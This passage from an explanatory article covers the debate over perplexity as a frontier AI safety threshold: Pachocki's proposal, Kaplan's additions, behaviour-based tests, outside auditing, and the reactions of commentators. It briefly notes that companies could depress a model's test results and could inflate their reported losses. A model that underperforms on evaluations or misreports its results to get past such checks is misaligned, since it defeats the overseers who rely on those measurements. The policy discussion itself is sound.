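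The added measures have faults too. A company can lower a model's test results by giving it poor instructions or too few attempts. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend partly on judgement, since nobody knows exactly how the same team would have done without it.

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) goes further than Kaplan and proposes basing the checkpoints on behaviour. O'Shei would test in isolated environments whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely. These tests are closer to the harm people want to prevent, but they cover only the situations the testers have thought of. Pachocki hoped to avoid this problem by using perplexity.

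Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. To check the loss, they could run an agreed test themselves, search the training data for copies of it, and check the tokenizer and the length of the text pieces. The Rupture Brief finds no such outside checks in either of OpenAI's November essays, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company has kept to a limit. Without someone in that role, competitors would have to trust each other's reported losses, which each company would have a reason to raise.

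Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than some headlines suggested. Kaplan says a complete system would need to deal with the drawbacks of loss, which is compatible with using loss, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include Kaplan's additions. Amodei also welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a common measure. Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative, and Kaplan's article partly answered him.

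Most independent commentators wanted to keep the score and add to it. Mowshowitz considered perplexity hard to regulate or compare but still "highly useful". Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible systems for pacing AI, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Larsen and colleagues favoured even a simple limit, under which companies would stop training models with a lower loss for at least a few months, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they ranked it below other proposals for slowing AI. Davidmanheim preferred to start by halting all training until companies agreed on the rules.

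The day after Pachocki's essay appeared, Cornelißen wrote that the real test was whether Anthropic, Google and the others would publish their scores, and that the proposal would remain an offer without comparable numbers. Anthropic has since published its curve, but it and OpenAI have not scored their models on the same text.
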